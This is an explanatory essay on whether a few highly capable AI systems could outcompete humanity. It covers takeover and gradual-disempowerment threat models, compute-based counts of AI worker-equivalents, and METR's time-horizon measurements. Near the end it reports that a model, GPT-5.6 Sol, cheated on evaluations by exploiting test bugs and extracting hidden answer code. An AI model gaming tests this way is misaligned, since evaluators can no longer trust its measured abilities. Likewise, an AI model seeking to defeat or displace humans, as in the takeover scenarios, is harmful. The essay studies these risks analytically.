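# Whether a few highly capable AI systems could outcompete a much larger human population

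## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could outcompete humanity is about economic and political power: who does the work that others pay for, who commands force, and whose wishes firms and governments must consider. Humans hold nearly all of that power today. They also seem to have a decisive advantage in numbers, since there are about eight billion of them and the most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies.

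The size of a group measures its strength only when its members are roughly alike and act together, and humans rarely act together. The number of AI systems is also ambiguous. A company may sell a single flagship system but run many instances of it at once. Adding an instance takes hardware and electricity, while raising and training another skilled adult takes about twenty years. So "a few AI systems" can mean a few companies or a few trained programs, and in either case millions of instances could be running.

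Writers make the claim in two forms. In the ability form, a few AI systems are so much better than people at planning, research, persuasion and similar work that human numbers cannot make up the difference. In the numbers form, each AI system is about as able as a competent person, and the danger comes from how many there are. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) sets out both. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first recaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI with "cognitive superpowers" might hack software across the world, manipulate people, generate great wealth, and design better weapons and better AI. He then drops the assumption of superpowers and supposes an AI that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer could do, but that exists in several hundred million copies from the start.

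Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, mixes the two forms in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. Fifty million is about 0.6 per cent of humanity. At ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 million ordinary people, or about 6 per cent of the human total, so the threat would have to come mainly from the quality of their thinking. But Amodei's speed figures are loose. Elsewhere in the essay he gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed, and at 100 times the country would match five billion people. Multiplying people by speed is also crude, because an hour's work by ten people is not equivalent to ten hours' work by one.

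### The basic terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines an AI model as the trained program that does the predicting or generating. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. An agent is an AI that makes plans to reach goals, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used almost the same wording a year and a half earlier, so the usage is fairly settled. An AI can meet this definition of an agent even if it does its tasks badly.

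A copy is one running instance of a model. The numbers form of the claim depends on the fact that many copies can run from the same trained model at once. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances, which could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Every copy starts with the model's full set of skills, so it does not have to learn the work first. The copies also share the same blind spots, and a mistake that one makes may turn up in all the others.

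Estimating how many copies of an AI system could run requires two terms, compute and token. Compute is computing power, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or in numbers of a reference chip such as Nvidia's H100. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Dividing the maximum number of tokens a stock of chips can produce in a day by the number needed to do a day of human work gives a first estimate of how many AI workers the chips could support.

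Alignment has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it means building or changing an AI so that its behaviour, goals and values are the intended ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also uses this sense and notes that the emphasis at present is mostly on behaviour. The wide sense covers markets, states and cultures as well as machines. An economy, for example, is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. Both senses matter for the claim, because a society can have many obedient machines and still move away from what its members would choose.

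### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess, or even at writing software, does not meet this definition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he describes three ways an intellect might meet it.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain on a computer, running at 10,000 times the speed of the original. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his passage, in which such a mind reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without sleep. Bostrom adds that a falling teacup would seem to take several hours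 to reach the carpet, but a one-metre drop lasts less than half a second and would seem to take about 75 minutes. The mind would still have to wait for physical processes, and waiting a week for a laboratory culture to grow would feel like 190 years. Amodei also writes that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI.

Digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to Bostrom's comparison in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter. This ratio can overstate how fast such minds would be, because a whole system's speed of thought also depends on how many operations each thought takes. Amodei expects AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed.

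EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, the nearest existing thing is a corporation. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. Corporations still fall short of Bostrom's standard, because he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. They also show a weakness of the collective form. The reading group's summary points out that if someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company responds no faster than the one employee standing there. Its thousands of other staff may have helped write a good procedure beforehand, but they add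 nothing in the moment.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees, or one chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster, could not draft a contract, because chimpanzees lack the ability and neither numbers nor speed supplies it. This is the hardest of the three forms to measure, because nobody has a good account of what ten times the quality would be, while ten times the speed or ten times as many minds has a clear meaning.

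The ability form of the claim relies on speed or quality. The numbers form resembles collective superintelligence but requires less. Karnofsky's copies have to rival humanity in population and resources, but they don't have to outperform every existing human organisation across the board, and he says explicitly that the argument works without superintelligence. The two forms may also merge over time. Bostrom held that the three kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks but that each could eventually bring about the others. By the same logic, a large enough population of human-level AI researchers might design more capable successors, turning an advantage in numbers into one in ability. That depends on how much extra researchers add to research, which people disagree about.

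### Defeat and displacement

People who discuss the claim often confuse two outcomes that have different causes. One is defeat, the outcome of a conflict that AI systems seek. Karnofsky uses the word literally to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes milder outcomes such as subtle manipulation. He sets aside why AI systems would want this and asks only whether they would succeed if they tried.

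AI can displace humans without hostile intent or a plan. Firms hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, officials and private citizens hand over decisions for similar reasons, and humans lose influence as a side effect. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this process with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more commonly discuss. An earlier version of the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argued that the process could happen even without a single transformative advance in AI.

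International surveys of AI risk make a similar distinction, though they don't always draw the line in the same place. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which the systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from a "passive" kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. Amodei likewise separates the question of whether his imagined country is hostile from the question of what happens if it "simply participates peacefully in the global economy".

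Evidence about the risk of defeat may be worthless for judging the risk of displacement, and vice versa. The risk of defeat depends on what goals AI systems have, whether copies would coordinate, and what they could do against armies and attempts to shut them down. The risk of displacement depends on wages, tax revenue, and how far institutions still need people to function. The remedies differ too. Alignment in the narrow sense would remove most of the reason to fear defeat, because no system would aim to defeat humans. Displacement could still happen, because every system could do exactly what its user asked while users collectively lost control of the economy.

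Peaceful displacement could make humans easier to defeat. Karnofsky expects by default that humans themselves will make AI systems numerous and powerful because doing so is profitable, and that this will leave humans vulnerable. Slow change can also end in a sudden break. In a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines critically, comparatively small harms from AI accumulate and weaken economic and political systems until a collapse becomes more likely. The paper also points out that the gradual accounts all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. That assumption needs its own support.

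### Where the idea came from

In 1951, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) explained how this could happen. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion" (the passage is reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Good nonetheless opened the paper by asserting that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguished the ways in which a machine might surpass people and the kinds of task each would suit. Karnofsky added in 2022 that AI no more able than humans could still take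 control if there were enough copies of it. Kulveit and colleagues added in 2025 that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system attacked them.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

The claim depends on a series of questions, and an answer that defeats one form of the claim may not defeat the other. The first question is how many AI workers the available compute could run. If it could run only a few thousand, the form based on numbers would fail, but the form based on ability could still hold because it doesn't require many workers.

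The capability gap measures how able those workers are. It is the difference between an AI system and a skilled human in speed, quality or reliability on a given kind of task. The gap has to be assessed task by task, because a system may be far ahead of people at one thing and useless at another. If AI leveled off near the standard of a good professional, the ability form of the claim would fail, but the numbers form would be unaffected.

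How number and ability combine depends on the kind of work. A customer-service department can put a thousand extra workers to use at once, but a research project may not be able to. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, and concluded that organisation is what limits science. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The commenter's counts come from a forum thread and are weak evidence, but either explanation would be a reason to doubt that a hundred million AI researchers would produce a hundred million times the research. This limit would matter much less for the numbers form of the claim in ordinary markets, where most jobs do not depend on everyone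 working on the same problem.

The last question is what all this would mean for conflict, markets and politics, and the answers can again differ among the three. AI systems might be unable to win a fight, or have no goal that would lead them to start one, and still take over most paid work. They might do so while people kept their votes, their property and a state accountable to them. AI might also remain a modest part of the economy and still be dangerous, if a few highly capable systems found a weakness in the networks everyone else relies on.

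## Counting how many AI workers could run

The numbers form of the claim needs a very large AI workforce. Its size comes from dividing the computing capacity available for running AI by the capacity that one worker-equivalent takes up. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time human on tasks the AI can perform. In symbols:

N = (C × s) ÷ w

Here C is the total stock of computing capacity, s is the share of it that runs AI workers rather than, for example, training new models, and w is the capacity per worker-equivalent. Analysts have done the division in arithmetic operations, tokens and memory, and the choice of unit changes the answer a great deal.

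Outsiders know C best, because analysts can estimate chip sales from chip makers' published accounts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and drew over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Companies only partly disclose s. The value of w is the least certain, because nobody has settled how much AI activity replaces a day of human work.

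### Training compute

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, come from the cost of a training run. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute that human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities such as the processing power of the brain. He supposed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. His footnote then divides one by the other:

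10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is 317 million years of running time, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. A developer that used the same amount of compute again could run about 300 million copies, each for a year. He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 per cent of it.

The result depends on the assumption that training takes far more compute than running a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much compute, as in Cotra's central estimate, the same total compute would support only 32 million copies. Karnofsky points out that using her central estimates throughout would still raise his total, because training compute would increase by a larger factor. His choice of a one-year period is also a convention. A developer that finished training in three months would own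 hardware fast enough to run about 1.3 billion copies at once, provided the chips had enough memory to hold them.

No developer is known to have used close to 10³⁰ FLOP to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and performance, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Karnofsky's running cost, that much compute would run about 160,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's own figure is a 2022 projection for a hypothetical machine, not an estimate of today's AI population. In 2022, the size of a training run was a reasonable basis for estimating how much hardware a developer would own. Since then, companies have released models to hundreds of millions of users, and analysts can estimate running capacity more directly.

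### Tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, its leading model at the time. Epoch compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number a person processes in a working day of reading, thinking and writing.

Epoch AI estimated the daily output in two ways. One starts from the hardware, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44 per cent, or 480,000, ran models for users. Epoch AI estimated that chips in service reach 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, which leaves around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, based on a guess that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, at two operations per parameter. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

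The usage-based estimate starts from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Software that calls the model directly adds perhaps a quarter more, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion. As a check, it cited Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. This is a loose check because "processed" may include text that the models read as well as text they wrote.

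Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute. That is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The first conversion treats a token from GPT-5 as equivalent to a token of human thought, so Epoch AI made a second one based on finished work. It used software tasks from METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people on tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day's work. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

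The token method has the advantage of starting from a real company, a real model and tasks that somebody has timed. But the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, and more data on OpenAI's chips would not narrow it much, because the number of tokens needed to match an hour of human work varies by task. Epoch AI mentions translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Debugging a large program can take more tokens than a human programmer's thinking time would suggest.

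Agents make token counts harder to interpret. At each step an agent rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far, and the provider caches this earlier text, storing it in processed form so that it doesn't have to process it in full again. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts made up more than 85 per cent of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Dividing the whole total by 240,000 would therefore give at least six times as many workers as the uncached tokens alone would.

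### The brain as a yardstick

An older method divides compute by the processing power of a human brain. Epoch AI also used this method for comparison, assuming that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a brain performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. That ratio does not follow from its figures, since 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

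The division above assumes that each brain works around the clock, while the token method assumes an eight-hour day. Using eight hours for both shrinks the gap further. Eight hours of brain activity take 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives 347,000 workers, about a twentieth of the token method's 7 million.

The brain method doesn't depend on how current models use tokens, so it can be applied to future systems whose token use nobody can know. But estimates of the brain's processing power are highly uncertain. Karnofsky assumed a tenth of the computing power per worker that Epoch AI used here, which by itself multiplies the number of workers by ten. A program also doesn't need to match a whole brain to do one person's job, much of which may use only a little of what the brain does. For systems that already exist, measured token use is better evidence.

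### Memory

A chip serving agents that work for hours may run out of memory before it runs out of processing capacity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, describes coding agents that run for hundreds of turns and routinely use more than 100,000 tokens of context, the text a model is working with. The chip has to store a record of that context for every session it serves, mostly in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, scarce and mounted next to the processor.

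Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can serve at the same time. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models.

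An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies 4.2 times the hours of an employee. The range becomes 139 to 718 million worker-equivalents, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million. They compare it with the population of the United States, 342 million, and with its roughly 100 million knowledge workers. It is between 3 and 14 per cent of Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age. The share of the world's labour force would be somewhat higher, since many people of working age neither have a job nor want one.

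The factor of 4.2 converts hours, so it gives a number of workers only if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. If an agent does a quarter as much, because it goes down wrong paths or someone has to redo its work, the range falls to 35 to 180 million. If it does ten times as much, the range rises to 1.4 to 7.2 billion. Li and Bye say that agents can work much faster than humans and that the quality of their work varies, so either adjustment could be right for some kinds of task. The number of sessions also depends on how fast each one runs. Providers aim for a speed that users will accept, and a provider willing to run agents more slowly could fit more of them on the same chip.

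The choice of model matters even more. When Li and Bye repeated the calculation with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, the same hardware supported about 1.9 billion concurrent agents. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, more than the world's working-age population. An estimate of how many AI workers could run therefore means little without a description of how capable they are.

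Even the frontier range is an upper limit, because it is calculated as if every chip ran agents and none trained new models. Li and Bye also warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of chips already made. For their revenue estimate, they assume that only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to the workforce leaves 28 to 144 million worker-equivalents. At current prices, these would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers are on course for roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year. Prices would have to fall, or demand would have to grow faster than it has, for all those agents to find paying work.

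### Putting the estimates on the same footing

The estimates run from about a hundred thousand to 8 billion, largely because they cover very different amounts of hardware.

| Method | Hardware covered | Worker-equivalents | Share of 5 billion people of working age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Karnofsky) | Compute equal to one 10³⁰ FLOP training run, around 2036 | 317 million | 6% |
| Tokens (Epoch AI) | OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | 0.14% (0.008% to 6%) |
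| Brain compute (Epoch AI's inputs) | The same OpenAI chips | 116,000 to 347,000 | 0.002% to 0.007% |
| Memory, frontier models (Li and Bye) | All chips that memory shipped in 2025–2027 allows | 139 to 718 million | 3% to 14% |
| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Li and Bye) | The same chips | 8 billion | 160% |

The token and memory methods can be compared on equal hardware. Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the world stock of January 2026 could have supported about 220 million worker-equivalents if every chip had run only a model like GPT-5. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, projects a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. By the token method, that stock could support about 1.5 billion workers, two to ten times the memory method's estimate for frontier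 models.

The difference is in the expected direction, because agents in 2026 carry far longer contexts than the average ChatGPT exchange of 2025, and each takes up more of a chip. The two methods are largely independent, and their estimates are within a factor of ten of each other, which is fair agreement given the token method's wide interval. Hundreds of millions of frontier-level worker-equivalents is a reasonable central guess for what all the world's hardware could run by the end of 2027, though tens of millions or low billions would not be surprising.

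### How fast the number is growing

The stock of AI chips is growing quickly, and its capacity to run agents has grown faster than its raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could handle. (Inference means running a trained model.) *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the same research, reports that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

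Li's index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request comes with 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens. Performance on this workload depends heavily on the size and speed of memory and on how fast chips pass data to each other. One GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, though its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. Tracking only FLOP over that year would have missed more than half of the growth.

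The index estimates chips' theoretical performance. In a check with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, a GB300's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure. An error of that size would halve any estimate of the number of AI workers based on the index, but it would not change the estimated growth rate if it applied equally to old and new chips.

Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold rise in total capacity. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform to improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times. Raw computing power has grown more steadily. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock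 grew at that rate from 15 million H100-equivalents, it would reach 94 million after two years, close to the 100 million in the AI 2027 forecast.

The cost of a given level of performance is falling faster still. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked it on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a software task that takes a person an hour for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer's time. A year later, if costs fell at the average rate, the same quality of work would cost between 8 and 77 cents.

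The 13 and the 4.6 can't be multiplied to show that the AI workforce grows sixtyfold a year, because both partly reflect better chips. The price trend also follows a fixed standard of performance, while many customers move to the newest model, which may cost as much per task as the old one did. But the fixed standard is the relevant one for the numbers form of the claim, which requires only competent workers. Once a system becomes competent at a task, the cost of running many copies of it falls quickly.

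AI 2027 contains the boldest forecast of this growth. It predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could use only 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of its best model, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people working without stopping, or 210 million full-time workers. This number falls within Li and Bye's range, but their range assumes the use of all the world's chips. If the leading company held a fifth of the world's compute, it would be using 1.2 per cent of the total, and the same number of workers per unit of compute worldwide would yield more than 17 billion workers. Part of the gap arises because Li and Bye do not account for speed when they convert agents to workers. But even if each of their agents did ten people's work, the top of their range would be 7.2 billion. The AI 2027 figure therefore requires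 much more output per chip than current serving data support.

### Where the counts mislead

All these methods measure how many sessions hardware could host, but many of those sessions may do nothing useful. An agent spends part of its time waiting for a program to finish or a person to answer. Users also set several copies to work on the same problem and keep only the best result, so ten copies deliver the output of one. Chips may also stand idle if demand is too low. Epoch AI says future demand for tokens is hard to estimate because it depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it. Li and Bye think a glut of agents is possible in 2027. Even if every copy does different work, each extra copy on a single project may add less than the one before.

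A more serious mistake is to treat worker-equivalents as jobs. The unit covers only tasks that the AI can perform, and most jobs include some that it can't. Suppose AI can do 70 per cent of the work in an occupation. A hundred worker-equivalents could then take over that part of the job for 143 people, but each of them would still have the other 30 per cent to do. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The test covered only one employer, a research organisation whose work is more demanding than most, but it is still strong evidence against treating 139 million worker-equivalents as 139 million replacement employees. Whether an AI could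 replace an employee also depends on its time horizon, the length of task it can finish unaided.

The count also doesn't show who directs the copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but Epoch AI notes that their AI laboratories get only part of them. Compute is more concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China.

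The formula can account for who controls the AI workers through s. If the three laboratories hold a quarter of the world's compute and each uses 44 per cent of its chips to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025, Li and Bye's 139 to 718 million worker-equivalents fall to between 15 and 79 million. Most of those would be working for customers on millions of separate tasks. Control hardly matters for displacement, since an AI worker competes with a human whoever owns the chip, but it matters a great deal for defeat, which depends on how many copies could act together. A total for the world's hardware overstates that number unless copies at rival companies would join in.

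The leading companies' share may not stay so low. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic's is probably growing faster. If that continues, a larger share of the world's AI workers will be copies of a few models, running on hardware that a few companies control.

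## Measuring how far AI ability exceeds human ability

What hundreds of millions of AI workers could achieve depends on how able each one is, and their ability varies so widely from task to task that an average can mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. The agents completed, without human help, 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of assignments to write the software that runs finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

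Even on one task, an AI may finish sooner than a person but do worse work and fail more often. Speed, quality, reliability and breadth therefore need separate measurements, and each measurement is incomplete.

### Speed, quality, reliability and breadth

Speed is the easiest advantage to observe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete. Much of this lead comes from taking fewer steps. An agent can often write a program in one go, while a person works by trial and error and looks more things up. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the software around it.

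Measuring an agent's speed only on the tasks it completes successfully leaves out the time people spend checking its work and redoing its failures. Suppose an agent finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes but succeeds only half the time. Someone spends 30 minutes checking each result and does the whole task by hand when the agent has failed. The average is 20 + 30 + (0.5 × 120) = 110 minutes, so an agent six times as fast as a person saves only ten minutes. If checking took 45 minutes, the average would be 125 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

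Quality is how good the finished work is, which a pass-or-fail test can't show. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried to measure it with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each one per cent gain in speed, which METR priced at about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

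METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best agents were better value than people on small budgets but worse value on larger ones. The project's maintainer judged roughly 70 per cent of the AI ideas usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal. These results come from one contest, the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

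Reliability matters most when a job has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 independent steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. METR does not report results at 99 per cent success because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the results.

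Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help with the mixed third if someone could tell which attempt had worked. A thousand copies would probably still fail the tasks that GPT-5 always fails, which limits how far extra copies can make up for a lack of ability.

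Breadth is the range of tasks an AI can do. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels of performance. It expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Any score for breadth therefore depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each gets.

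### How METR fits a time horizon

The time horizon is the best-known attempt to express AI ability in human terms. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as:

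odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success.

The time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, while Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. Using the 16-hour figure, cutting task length to a quarter raises the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so β is about 1 and the odds are inversely proportional to task length. If the same curve held at higher success rates, 99 per cent success would require tasks of 16 hours ÷ 99, or about ten minutes. This extrapolates well beyond what METR has tested, but it shows why a 16-hour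 horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model to do two days of work.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a human needs to complete it, not by how long an agent can run unattended. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones.

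### Why the 2026 values became unreliable

The 2025 paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then seemed to speed up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

To locate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. METR now labels every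 value above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating has made AI ability even harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating, and considered neither estimate reliable.

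By September, METR was using other tests for new models. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied partly on five tasks, including a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures fit the earlier data, since 16 hours in spring would grow at that rate to about 42 hours by September, five months later.

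### Test results and real work

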